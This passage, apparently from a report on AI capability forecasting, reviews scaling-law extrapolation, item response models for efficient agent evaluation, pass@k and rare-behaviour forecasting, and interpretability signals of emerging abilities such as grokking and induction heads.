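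Zhang and colleagues also found that only the first of their principal components rose clearly with compute. Ruan and colleagues had reported that the lower components generally rose too, but they looked within single families of base models. If a dangerous skill depends heavily on one of the lower components, such as programming, compute may predict that skill less well than it predicts the average benchmark score.

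To save runs, Zhang and colleagues chose which models to test using an I-optimal design, which is similar to V-optimality. It minimises the curve's average uncertainty across the range of compute, with a bonus for covering every part of that range. They assumed that testing costs grow with model size and added models one at a time, each time choosing the one that gave the most information for its cost. Spending about 20% of the full testing budget gave nearly the same boundary as spending all of it, and 5% was enough on two of the benchmarks.

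These reductions depend on having thousands of models, many of them variants of the same few base models. A team that follows only the strongest models has far fewer to test. A fifth of the 14 models METR recently added would be about three, too few to fit a curve with four parameters.

### Beyond the largest model tested

In all three tests, Zhang and colleagues counted newer models only if their compute lay within the range of the older ones, to avoid extrapolation. The tests therefore show how well a boundary holds over time, but a threshold forecast usually also has to extrapolate to higher compute.

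An S-shaped curve is particularly hard to extrapolate from its lower end. Suppose two curves have the same steepness ($b = 2$), but one levels off at 100% and the other at 50%, perhaps because half the tasks need a skill that does not come from compute alone.

| Compute, relative to the largest model tested | Score if the ceiling is 100% | Score if the ceiling is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
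| 1 | 10% | 9% |
| 10 | 45% | 31% |
| 100 | 86% | 46% |

An evaluator would need over 4,000 independent tasks to distinguish the two curves using the largest model tested, because their scores at that model's compute differ by less than one percentage point. At a hundred times that compute, they differ by 40 points. If the threshold were a score of 60%, one curve would cross it and the other never would. Testing fewer models makes this problem only slightly worse, since even a full set of small models doesn't solve it. Knowing why some tasks are harder than others would help more than testing additional small models.

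Ruan and colleagues tested their curves on models trained with more compute than those used for the fit. However, they had already measured the stronger models on the standard benchmarks, so they extrapolated only the link from capability to task score.

### A forecast for early 2026 and its outcome

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues tried to forecast how well AI agents would perform at the beginning of 2026. They compared six methods. Two predicted a benchmark score directly from either training compute or release date. The other four first used compute or release date to predict a general measure of capability, then used that measure to predict the benchmark score. The general measure was either the first principal component or an Elo rating, which is based on people choosing the better of two models' answers.

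They backtested the methods on 38 models, then forecast by using release date to predict Elo rating and Elo rating to predict benchmark score. Using dates avoids the problem of unpublished compute, but it changes the structural assumption. The forecaster now assumes only that the industry will keep improving at its recent pace, whatever the cause, rather than that a certain amount of compute produces a certain ability.

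The forecast covered three benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, Pimpale and colleagues predicted 54% for agents with simple, general-purpose tools and 87% for the best agents. The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, so the higher forecast was about six points too high. A forecast of no progress beyond the 71.7% scored by OpenAI's o3 model would have been about nine points too low. The 80.9% score can't be used to check the 54% forecast, because it came from the best agent rather than a typical simple one.

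People also forecast scores that were too high. The median answer in a survey of 421 forecasters was 88%. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, predicted 85% by the middle of 2025, but AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that the best actual score by then was 74.5%. Epoch AI reports that 87% of the problems had been solved at least once by at least one of the models it had run. To reach either forecast, a single agent would have had to solve about as many problems as all of those models combined.

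For RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, the forecast was instead too low. On its scale, 0 is the performance of the starting code and 1 is that of a human expert's solution. Pimpale and colleagues forecast 0.73, and Epoch AI gives 1.13 for Gemini 3 Pro. That score covers only five of the seven tasks, so the size of the error is uncertain, but the forecast was below the expert standard and the measured score was above it. Other sources may use a different scale. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* counts each run as a pass or a failure, so its scores of 62% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6 can't be compared with the forecast of 0.73.

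The third benchmark, Cybench, consists of tasks from professional hacking competitions. The best score rose from 35% to 82% during 2025, while the median forecaster in the survey expected it to reach 62%. Epoch AI read the forecasters' explanations and suggests that they underestimated progress because some did not extrapolate the existing trend and some thought that companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores.

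Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecast might be too low because it ignored recent advances in letting models compute for longer before answering. This may explain why the RE-Bench forecast was too low, although the same advances did not raise the best SWE-bench score to its forecast. Forecasts based on a single trend in general capability thus erred in opposite directions on different tasks. The RE-Bench error is more worrying for early warning, because a team that had planned its safeguards around the forecast of 0.73 would have been late, whereas an overestimate only makes a team prepare too early.

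### Tasks that do not follow the curve

Many tasks may have no reliable curve to extrapolate. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study of how task scores depend on loss. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 (39%). On the rest, they fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or were too noisy to classify.

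Trends also depended on the experimental set-up. CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, had a clean trend in one research group's experiments and an up-and-down pattern in another's, partly because the groups offered different numbers of answer choices. Changing the text used to measure the loss could reverse which of two training datasets appeared better. A developer who changes the test therefore has to check whether a smooth trend still holds. The three researchers caution that their data came from only two projects and that better methods might overcome the problem.

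Some of the irregularity may come from careless experiments. Lourie and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters and predicted the loss of one with 268 million. They varied how many combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, they tried for each size. With 4 combinations no scaling law was visible, with 64 it was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models are more sensitive to these settings than large ones, so poor tuning distorts the lower end of the curve most. The smallest models each train in under an hour on one processor, but a developer needs hundreds of small runs. Lourie and colleagues still warn that small errors in the loss compound when a forecaster extrapolates.

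Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that going through the loss is part of the problem, because errors in the two steps add up. They trained 130 models and fitted accuracy $Q$ directly to compute:

$$-\ln Q = \frac{K}{C^{r}}$$

On multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled the scores so that random guessing scored zero. They then predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times the compute of any model used in the fit. The average error across 12 benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on the school mathematics test GSM8K.

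Two points is close, but a small error in the score can mean a large error in the predicted date of a crossing. Suppose a model scores 50% and the threshold is 80%. If $r = 0.3$, a model with 6.7 times the compute should score 68%, and reaching 80% takes 44 times the compute. If $r = 0.25$, the score at 6.7 times the compute is 65%, three points lower, but reaching 80% takes 93 times the compute. An evaluator could hardly distinguish the two exponents at the smaller scale, but with the lower one, reaching the threshold takes more than twice as much compute.

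Forecasters can also train a neural network to make the predictions instead of fitting a formula. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a network that predicts a model's later accuracy from its accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for S-shaped curves, and it also worked on model families outside its training data. This method assumes less about the shape of the curve but needs a large collection of past training runs. It also needs earlier scores from the model being forecast, so it would be most useful to a developer who tests saved versions during training.

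Krajewski and colleagues fitted their formula only to models that scored at least five points above guessing, because lower scores were too noisy. For a dangerous capability, the scores that matter most may all be near zero until shortly before the threshold. The strongest response to this problem is *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), which makes each task easier by giving the model part of the answer, such as the first 30% of a worked solution or the whole solution with most of the words hidden. Small models that fail every original problem solve some of the hinted ones, and their scores rise smoothly as the hints grow.

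The structural assumption is that a hint works like extra compute. With $H$ for the amount of help and $c = \log_{10} C$, van Adrichem and colleagues fit a single S-shaped curve to the sum

$$\beta_1 c + \beta_2 H + \beta_3$$

and then set $H = 0$ to predict the score without help. If the assumption holds, a given increase in $H$ is worth the same multiple of compute for every model, so the results with hints reveal the shape of a curve that the small models could never trace on their own.

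In their best test, they used models trained with up to $10^{20}$ FLOPs to predict the GSM8K score of a model trained with a thousand times as much compute. The forecast was within three points of the actual score of 25.9%. An ordinary scaling law gave a forecast 13 points too low, and adding models with up to $10^{22}$ FLOPs only reduced the error to 12 points. In this test, a developer could have replaced its larger and far more expensive training runs with hinted tests of small models and obtained a better forecast. Across several model families, and with two harder benchmarks included, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

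Van Adrichem and colleagues acknowledge that the exchange rate between hints and compute was steadier for some model families and benchmarks than for others. They also left out of their main comparison the cases in which every model scored zero without hints. Those cases matter for early warning because a method that wrongly predicts success in them would raise false alarms.

Applying the idea to hacking or other dangerous tasks would take more work. All three benchmarks have short, checkable answers, and the two simplest ways of giving hints require a worked solution. AISI's older cyber ranges have planted routes that provide one, but Zero Energy had none until the Astra models broke in. AISI could now give weaker models part of a successful attack and see whether their scores would have predicted the jump. The backtest would have to account for hints that give away the one insight on which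 the whole attack depends. Such a hint would not act like a little more compute, so the smooth curve with hints could predict success for models that would never have broken in without help.

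## Models of task difficulty: fewer tasks and attempts for each AI model

If an AI model passes a hard hacking task, an evaluator can be fairly confident that it would also pass an easy one. Exam designers have long used item response models to quantify that confidence. An item response model places each AI model's ability and each task's difficulty on the same scale and predicts success from the gap between them. If those placements are accurate, the evaluator can run some of the tasks and calculate the likely results of the rest.

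### Placing models and tasks on one scale

In the two-parameter version, an AI model passes a task with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ the task's difficulty and $a$ how sharply the task separates stronger models from weaker ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. A model one unit above the task passes 73% of the time if $a = 1$ and 95% of the time if $a = 3$.

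The evaluator estimates $a$ and $b$ from the results of earlier models, then holds them fixed and estimates a new model's ability as the value that makes its results most likely. Suppose five tasks have difficulties of −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, all with $a = 1$. One model passes the tasks at −1 and 0 and fails the one at 1. Its estimated ability is 0.8, the value at which the expected number of passes on those three tasks is two. Another model passes the tasks at 1 and 2 and fails the one at 3, so its estimated ability is 2.8. Both models passed two tasks out of three, but the second model's estimate is higher because its tasks were harder.

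The same formula estimates the weaker model's chance of passing the tasks that nobody ran, which is 23% at difficulty 2 and 10% at difficulty 3. Adding these to its two passes gives 2.33 expected passes out of five, or a score of 47%. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) estimates full benchmark scores this way.

Models of task difficulty can use fewer runs because they assume that a single number describes an AI model's ability, and that a task is equally difficult for all AI models of the same ability. Some versions relax the first assumption by allowing several abilities. The second fails when a developer has trained an AI model on the test questions, as does the assumption that model families share a curve.

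### The information in one task

A result is most informative when it is hard to predict. Statisticians measure this with the Fisher information, which for a single attempt is

$$I = a^2\,p(1-p)$$

The standard error of the estimated ability is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information. A well-matched task, which the model passes half the time, contributes $0.25a^2$ to that total, about 13 times as much as the $0.0196a^2$ from an easy task that it passes 98% of the time. With $a = 1$, reducing the standard error to 0.3 takes 45 well-matched tasks or 567 easy ones. The three results in the example above give a standard error of 1.3, which is far too large to be useful.

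The saving therefore depends on having tasks that the new model sometimes fails. As models improve, $p$ rises on every existing task. Once failures are rare, halving the failure rate roughly halves the information, so the evaluator needs about twice as many tasks for the same precision. If the model passes every task, the calculation gives no best estimate of its ability, because a higher ability always makes a perfect record more likely. The evaluator learns that the model's ability exceeds the difficulty of the hardest tasks, but not by how much. Irregular's short network-attack tasks had this problem with GPT-6 Astra, so no selection of them could have measured its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol.

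Tasks that no model has passed cause the opposite problem. Their difficulty could be just above the best model's ability or far above it, and the results so far would look much the same. These tasks are often the closest to a capability threshold.

### Joining benchmarks together

Individual benchmarks are soon too easy, so a long record of progress has to combine several. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this with an item response model in which whole benchmarks take the place of tasks. Their method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI keeps up to date. The expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

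$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as before, $C_m$ the model's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ its slope. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula by least squares to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. That is only 19% of the possible combinations. Two models that never took the same benchmark can still be compared through other models that link their benchmarks, so Ho and colleagues dropped any model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer.

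The formula depends only on differences between capability and difficulty, so the scale has no natural zero or unit. Setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1 fixes both. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 at its high setting has 2.65. The published index uses different units. The capability scores predict METR's time horizons fairly well, with an $R^2$ of 0.85, although they were estimated without any information about how long tasks take people.

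A single index number does not show where a model is unusually strong or weak. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the set of software problems discussed earlier, while several Claude models scored lower than predicted on a benchmark that involves images. A model that is unusually good at programming could therefore reach a hacking threshold sooner than expected from its index. The method also uses average scores instead of results on individual questions, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight.

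The more serious weakness for early warning is at the top of the scale, where Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models have scored well on them yet. An evaluator who used those estimates to forecast when models would pass the benchmarks would predict too late a date.

### Adaptive tests of agents

In an adaptive test, the evaluator updates the estimate of the model's ability after every attempt, then runs the remaining task that gives the most information at that level. Tasks get harder while the model keeps passing and easier while it keeps failing.

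Johnson and Helm (2026), in *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces*, tested this on 107 software agents and 65 command-line agents. To predict each agent's score on the full benchmark, they calibrated the tasks only on agents built on other families of AI models. The table shows the two-parameter model's average error in percentage points.

| Tasks run | SWE-bench Verified, random tasks | SWE-bench Verified, adaptive | Terminal-Bench 2.0, random tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.0, adaptive |
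|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.7 | 8.0 | 13.7 | 11.2 |
| 5 | 8.8 | 6.2 | 9.7 | 6.7 |
| 20 | 4.8 | 3.4 | 5.2 | 3.9 |

The tasks came from sets of 100 software problems and 89 command-line problems, so 20 tasks is about a fifth of each set. The raw pass rate on 20 random tasks had errors of 8.2 and 7.3 points, so the difficulty model helped even without adaptive selection. But an evaluator can't report the raw pass rate from an adaptive test, because the test selects tasks near the agent's limit. On Terminal-Bench, that rate was off by 13.2 points after 20 tasks.

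The record of an agent's actions provides more information than whether it passed or failed. Johnson and Helm had a language model summarise each record, then predicted an agent's score from how closely its behaviour resembled that of earlier agents. Adding this information to the item response model reduced the error after one randomly chosen software task from 12.7 to 8.1 points. After 20 adaptively chosen tasks, it made no difference on SWE-bench and almost none on Terminal-Bench.

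Evaluators can also save runs by estimating an agent's ability from its components. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) treats this ability as the sum of a contribution from the agent's AI model and one from its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its work. It reports that this starting estimate was as accurate as one based on about ten random tasks. The estimate would presumably help less with an entirely new AI model, whose contribution nobody has measured in other agents.

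She and Lin's study is closer to routine monitoring because it followed one agent as its developers changed it. The agent answers questions about data and has tens of thousands of monthly users. They calibrated on 287 runs of a 519-question benchmark from the first 28 days and tested on 287 runs from the next 24 days. With 200 questions, an adaptive test that modeled several abilities came within 1.03 points of the full score on average. Random sampling would have needed about 330 questions to be as accurate.

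She and Lin also tried reusing old results for questions that the agent had consistently passed or failed in the past week. This was less accurate than random sampling, with an average error of 1.54 points when about 69% of the questions were run, compared with 0.93 for a random sample of 67%. Even for a single agent over a few weeks, consistent past results were a poor substitute for new ones. She and Lin eventually adopted a fixed subset of questions spread evenly over the range of difficulty, which was less accurate than the best adaptive test but simpler to run.

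### When the new model is stronger than the old ones

A team looking for a capability threshold cares most about models that are better than any it has seen, but these tests mostly involve agents of similar strength. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao ran a harder test on seven benchmarks of ordinary questions in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026). They calibrated each method on 30 models from the weaker half of a leaderboard, then used a tenth of the questions to predict the scores of the strongest 30% of models on the leaderboard. Errors below are root-mean-square, in percentage points.

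| Method | New models similar to the old ones | New models much stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Questions chosen for how well they predict the total score | 1.9 | 11.4 |
| Subset and prediction based on an item response model | 2.4 | 4.3 |
| Random questions, simple average | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| Random questions, with a correction based on older models | 3.0 | 3.6 |

The method that was most accurate under familiar conditions became one of the least accurate for stronger models. Its regression had learned which questions separated weak models from one another, and strong models may pass all of them. The item response model was more accurate, but a simple random sample was more accurate still. The corrected version of random sampling predicts the new model's answers from those of older models, then uses the new model's actual answers to remove the average error. Bowyer and colleagues warn against using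 the questions they selected on models much better or worse than those in the calibration set.

In a related experiment on comparing models' answers in pairs, *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that removing the strongest reference models worsened results much more than removing the weakest. But a team lacks strong reference models when a new model is ahead of all the others. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) reports that carefully chosen random subsets outperformed learned ones by the most when only a handful of calibration models were available.

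*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) proposes a simpler rule for agent benchmarks, which is to keep only the tasks that agents passed in 30% to 70% of earlier attempts. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks on seven benchmarks and largely preserved the ranking of agents. On an eighth benchmark, SciCode, only four of the 65 tasks were in that range, too few for the rule to work.

Predictions of absolute scores lost more accuracy than predictions of rankings. With the best selection method for each benchmark, the average $R^2$ for predicted scores fell from 0.90 in the easiest test to 0.65 when the agents used an unfamiliar scaffold. Ndzomga therefore advises against using this protocol to measure an absolute level of capability. A capability threshold is an absolute level, so a model can rank first without having crossed it. Ndzomga also notes that a large jump in ability can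 make the chosen tasks obsolete and require running the full benchmark.

Another drawback of the rule for early warning is that it removes the tasks that almost every agent fails. A first success on one of those tasks may be the event the evaluator is waiting for. Keeping a few of them in every test would make the score only slightly more precise, but it would give the evaluator a chance to see that success.

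Even if the current model's capability were known exactly, the date when a later model will reach a threshold would be uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimate that leading models gain 0.55 units a year on their scale. At that rate, an error of 0.1 in the current model's capability shifts the predicted date by about two months. But the 95% interval for the rate runs from 0.45 to 0.67, so a threshold one unit away could be anywhere from 18 to 27 months off. Running more tasks on the current model would do little to narrow that range, which also assumes that the trend continues.

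### Predicting many attempts from a few

A criminal with access to an AI model can attempt the same task thousands of times. If the model succeeds with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. At a 1% success rate, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63%. Pass@k is the average of this chance over a set of tasks. An evaluator who has made fewer than $k$ attempts per task needs an assumption to estimate pass@k.

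One common approach is to plot pass@k against $k$ on logarithmic axes and extend a straight line. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) identifies several flaws in this approach. The points on the plot all come from the same attempts, so their errors are correlated, and some points are much noisier than others. Ordinary regression assumes independent errors with equal variance. The straight-line pattern may also appear only at values of $k$ far beyond those observed, or never. In the paper's tests, the line often predicted that the model would solve more than 100% of the tasks.

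Another existing method groups tasks by their observed success rates and fits a smooth distribution to the groups. Kazdan and colleagues found that it gave too many tasks a success rate near zero and consistently underestimated success over many attempts, which is more dangerous for a safety team than overestimating it.

They instead assume that success rates across tasks follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. They fit it directly to the number of successes and attempts on each task, which takes account of how little a handful of attempts reveals. The share of tasks still unsolved after $k$ attempts is then

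$$1-\text{pass@}k = \prod_{i=0}^{k-1}\frac{\beta+i}{\alpha+\beta+i}$$

If success rates across tasks follow a beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$, *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) shows that the expected share of tasks still unsolved after $k$ attempts falls in proportion to $k^{-\alpha}$ for large $k$. The forecast therefore depends on how many tasks have success rates close to zero. Suppose two sets of tasks both have an average success rate of 10%. In the first, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 4.5$, and the model solves about 80% of the tasks within 100 attempts at each. In the second, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.9$, and the model solves only about 41%, because far more of the tasks are nearly impossible. An evaluator who makes one attempt per task will see about 10% success in both cases, however many tasks there are.

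Since the hardest tasks matter most, Kazdan and colleagues direct more attempts to them. Their rule gives the next attempt to the task with the fewest successes so far and breaks ties in favour of the task with the fewest attempts. They also derive the ideal allocation for a simpler estimator, in which the number of attempts on a task is proportional to

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)^{2k-1}}$$

For $k = 100$, a task with a success rate of 1 in 200 should get about 30 times as many attempts as one with a rate of 1 in 20. The model will almost certainly solve the 1 in 20 task at least once in 100 attempts, so knowing its exact success rate hardly affects the forecast. An evaluator measuring ability would instead prefer tasks that the model passes half the time.

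They tested the method on programming contests, mathematics problems and a set of harmful requests, using existing records of 10,000 attempts at each of roughly 100 to 200 problems. In one comparison, they made forecasts from 10,000 attempts in total, 1% or less of the full record. Their predictions were closest to the truth across the models and datasets. But on real data, they could not easily separate the benefit of the allocation rule from the benefit of the better fit. In simulations, the rule helped most when a few very hard tasks were mixed with many easy ones.

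These forecasts depend heavily on the assumed beta distribution. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) argues that $n$ attempts per task determine only $n$ summary numbers (moments) of the distribution of success rates, even with unlimited tasks. Distributions that share those numbers can give different forecasts for more than $n$ attempts. With METR's six attempts per task, for instance, a task that an AI model solves once in 10,000 tries is hard to distinguish from an impossible one. Kazdan and colleagues could not check success rates below 1 in 10,000 either. They also assume that attempts are independent, which excludes an agent that learns from its failures or an attacker who revises a prompt after each refusal.

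### Rare behaviours in large deployments

A deployed model answers millions of different requests, and a safety test covers a tiny fraction of them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the worst results of a large deployment from a small test. For each query, they measured the probability of a harmful answer, even if the model refused almost every time. This gives more information than recording one refusal.

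They then used extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood. Let $Q(n)$ be the probability of a harmful answer that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that the upper tail has a particular shape, called a Gumbel tail, after a transformation that stretches out small probabilities. It follows that

$$-\ln Q(n) = \frac{A}{n^{g}}$$

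where the constants $A$ and $g$ come from the ten riskiest queries in the test. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 typically produces a harmful answer one time in a million, and the riskiest in 1,000 does so one time in 10,000. Then $-\ln Q$ falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a reduction of a third. The formula predicts another reduction of a third for every tenfold increase in queries, so the riskiest query in 100,000 would produce a harmful answer about one time in 60.

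Jones and colleagues generated queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of the forecasts for the riskiest query were that close. Their method underestimated that query's risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries instead of fitting only the riskiest ones. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a developer could use the forecast to decide whether to strengthen a safeguard before release.

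Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a developer can calculate without generating any answers. Measuring whether the model gives useful instructions in any wording took at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries, for a total of at least a million. In that version, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether some query would succeed more than half the time. The method needs fewer queries, but the extra attempts at each one offset part of that saving. On a task like AISI's Zero Energy range, where a successful attack took many hours, 100 attempts at each variation would be impractical.

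A developer with access to a model's internals can estimate the probability of rare harmful answers from fewer samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes sampling from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then reweighting the results to match the original. This method can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. With 500 samples from the original model, the chance of seeing one such answer is about 5%.

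Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, and they assume that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution. Attackers who adapt their queries to the model would break that assumption, and ordinary users might too, as they find new uses for a more capable model. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often 12 models would consume extreme amounts of computing resources, and found that the probabilities varied substantially with both the model and the set of prompts. A developer therefore has to measure the riskiest queries again for each new model, which is possible only once that model exists.

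## Knowledge of how a capability forms inside a model

A developer can look for a new ability during training by examining the network. If an evaluator knew which internal parts an ability needs, they could watch for those parts before any test score changed, much as Lade and Gross tracked births and deaths instead of waiting for a population to shrink. An evaluator who knows less about the internals could measure the component skills of a task, or train a weaker model on the task to see how close it is to learning it. For each method, it matters whether anyone made the prediction before knowing the outcome and whether the method saved evaluation runs.

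### A network that learns to add

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to add two numbers modulo 113. This means dividing the sum by 113 and keeping the remainder, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network soon answered all the training pairs correctly but still failed on the test pairs. After about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

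Researchers call it grokking when a network's test accuracy jumps long after its training accuracy has become perfect. These two measurements can't be used to predict the jump. As Xu (2026) points out in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, a network with perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy may generalise soon or never.

Nanda and colleagues took the finished network apart and found that it adds by rotating around a circle. For each possible answer $c$ to $a + b$, it calculates

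$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right)$$

which equals 1 when $c$ is correct. It does this for five values of $k$, called frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and adds the results. One frequency would not be enough. With $k = 14$ alone, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, almost the same as the correct one. With all five, weighted equally, that wrong answer scores 1.4 and the correct one scores 5.

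Nanda and colleagues used this explanation to define two measures of progress. The restricted loss is the network's loss when they keep only the five frequencies in its output. The excluded loss is its loss on the training pairs when they remove only those five. Removing them raises this loss a little if the network has memorised its answers, but a lot if it relies on the circular method.

| Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | What the network is doing |
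|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls | Memorising the training pairs |
| 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises | Building the circular method |
| 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off | Discarding the memorised answers |

The circular method was therefore forming for about 8,000 epochs before the test loss moved. But nobody could have used these measures as a warning at the time, because calculating them requires the five frequencies, which came from the finished network. A new run may settle on different frequencies, so someone monitoring it would not know which ones to keep. Nanda and colleagues also say that they cannot predict when the jump will happen. Their measures saved no evaluation runs, since they required a full analysis of the network and extra measurements throughout training.

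### Abrupt changes in language models

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of interpretability research, describes similar sequences in language models. In one study, internal structures that track grammar formed before scores on a grammar test improved. In another, circuits for recalling facts formed while factual knowledge was still on a plateau. According to the review, however, nearly all such evidence is retrospective, because researchers usually study the completed mechanism, derive a measure from it and then apply that measure to versions of the model saved earlier in training.

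Even a tiny model can change abruptly while its loss falls smoothly. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a 3.6-million-parameter network on Shakespeare, one character at a time. The loss fell smoothly, but the statistics of the network's word use shifted at around epochs 230 to 250. The variety of non-words peaked and then collapsed, while the average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. This is weak evidence for early warning, because Hong and Hong measured the network's output instead of its internal parts and identified the shift afterwards. They also did extra testing, generating 30,000 tokens from each saved version.

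Stronger evidence that internal changes cause such jumps comes from a study of attention heads, the components of a transformer that select which earlier tokens to take information from. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined five sizes of Pythia model, with ten versions of each that differed in their random starting values, or seed. On a task that required repeating a sequence, models of the same size learned at very different times, and some of the smaller ones never did. Inserting the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the jump into the model saved just before it recovered most of the improvement.

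The model therefore could not gain the ability until the patterns formed. But both appeared between the same two saved versions of the model, which were usually 1,000 training steps apart, so the experiment could not show any lead time.

### Forecasts fixed in advance

The capability researchers have come closest to forecasting is induction, the ability to continue a pattern from earlier in the same text. For example, after reading "A B … A", the model predicts B. This takes two kinds of attention head. A previous-token head records, at each token, which token came before it, and an induction head uses those records to find what followed the earlier A. The induction head needs those records to work, so the previous-token head should form first.

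One way to forecast induction doesn't require looking inside the model at all. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that it appears after about

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

training updates, where $B$ is the number of text sequences per update and $C$ the length of each sequence in tokens. The formula's values had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed ones, for models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. A developer knows $B$ and $C$ before training starts, so this forecast requires no evaluation runs.

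Even a correlation that high, over such a wide range, leaves room for large errors in a single case. Pythia models train on 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per update. For these models, the formula predicts induction after about 390 updates, or 0.8 billion tokens. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) found almost no induction in them at 1.07 billion tokens and strong induction at 2.1 billion. Part of the gap may come from definitions, since Aoyama and colleagues date induction from the start of its rise. The formula also gives the same date for every seed.

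Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, with identical settings but different seeds, and tried to predict when each would acquire induction. They acquired it between steps 5,650 and 7,400. A warning was triggered when a score for previous-token attention passed 0.10, a median of 975 steps before induction appeared. Training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of notice. A forecaster who knew only the full range of steps could have predicted induction to within a 1,750-step window, and the warning narrowed that window to 300 steps.

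Howe then fixed the rule and published it before training new networks under different conditions.

| Networks | Forecast | Induction appeared inside the window |
|---|---|---|
| Original set-up, seeds not used to set the window | 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm | 15 of 15 |
| Wider networks, less repetition in the text | Same | 10 of 10 |
| New artificial language | Same | 9 of 10 |
| New learning rate | 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the alarm | 5 of 5 |

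The last forecast uses a ratio because the fixed gap had failed. Halving the learning rate, which controls the size of each training update, made the gap 2.27 times as long. Looking back over 80 runs, Howe found that the alarm typically came 84% of the way to induction. This ratio holds under more conditions than the fixed gap but is much less precise. For an alarm at step 5,500, it gives a window of almost 1,400 steps, not much narrower than the range of dates in the original 30 networks.

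Howe also tested for false alarms, which Lade and Gross did not. He built networks that could not learn induction, either because their training text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. None set off the alarm. He then designed a language in which knowing the previous token is useful even without induction. The alarm went off in all ten of the networks trained on this language that could not learn induction. The rule relied on previous-token heads forming only as a step toward induction, which was not the case in this language. Requiring the network to show some partial copying ability at the same time removed the false alarms. This combined rule produced no false alarms across 33 networks that could not learn induction, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 9%.

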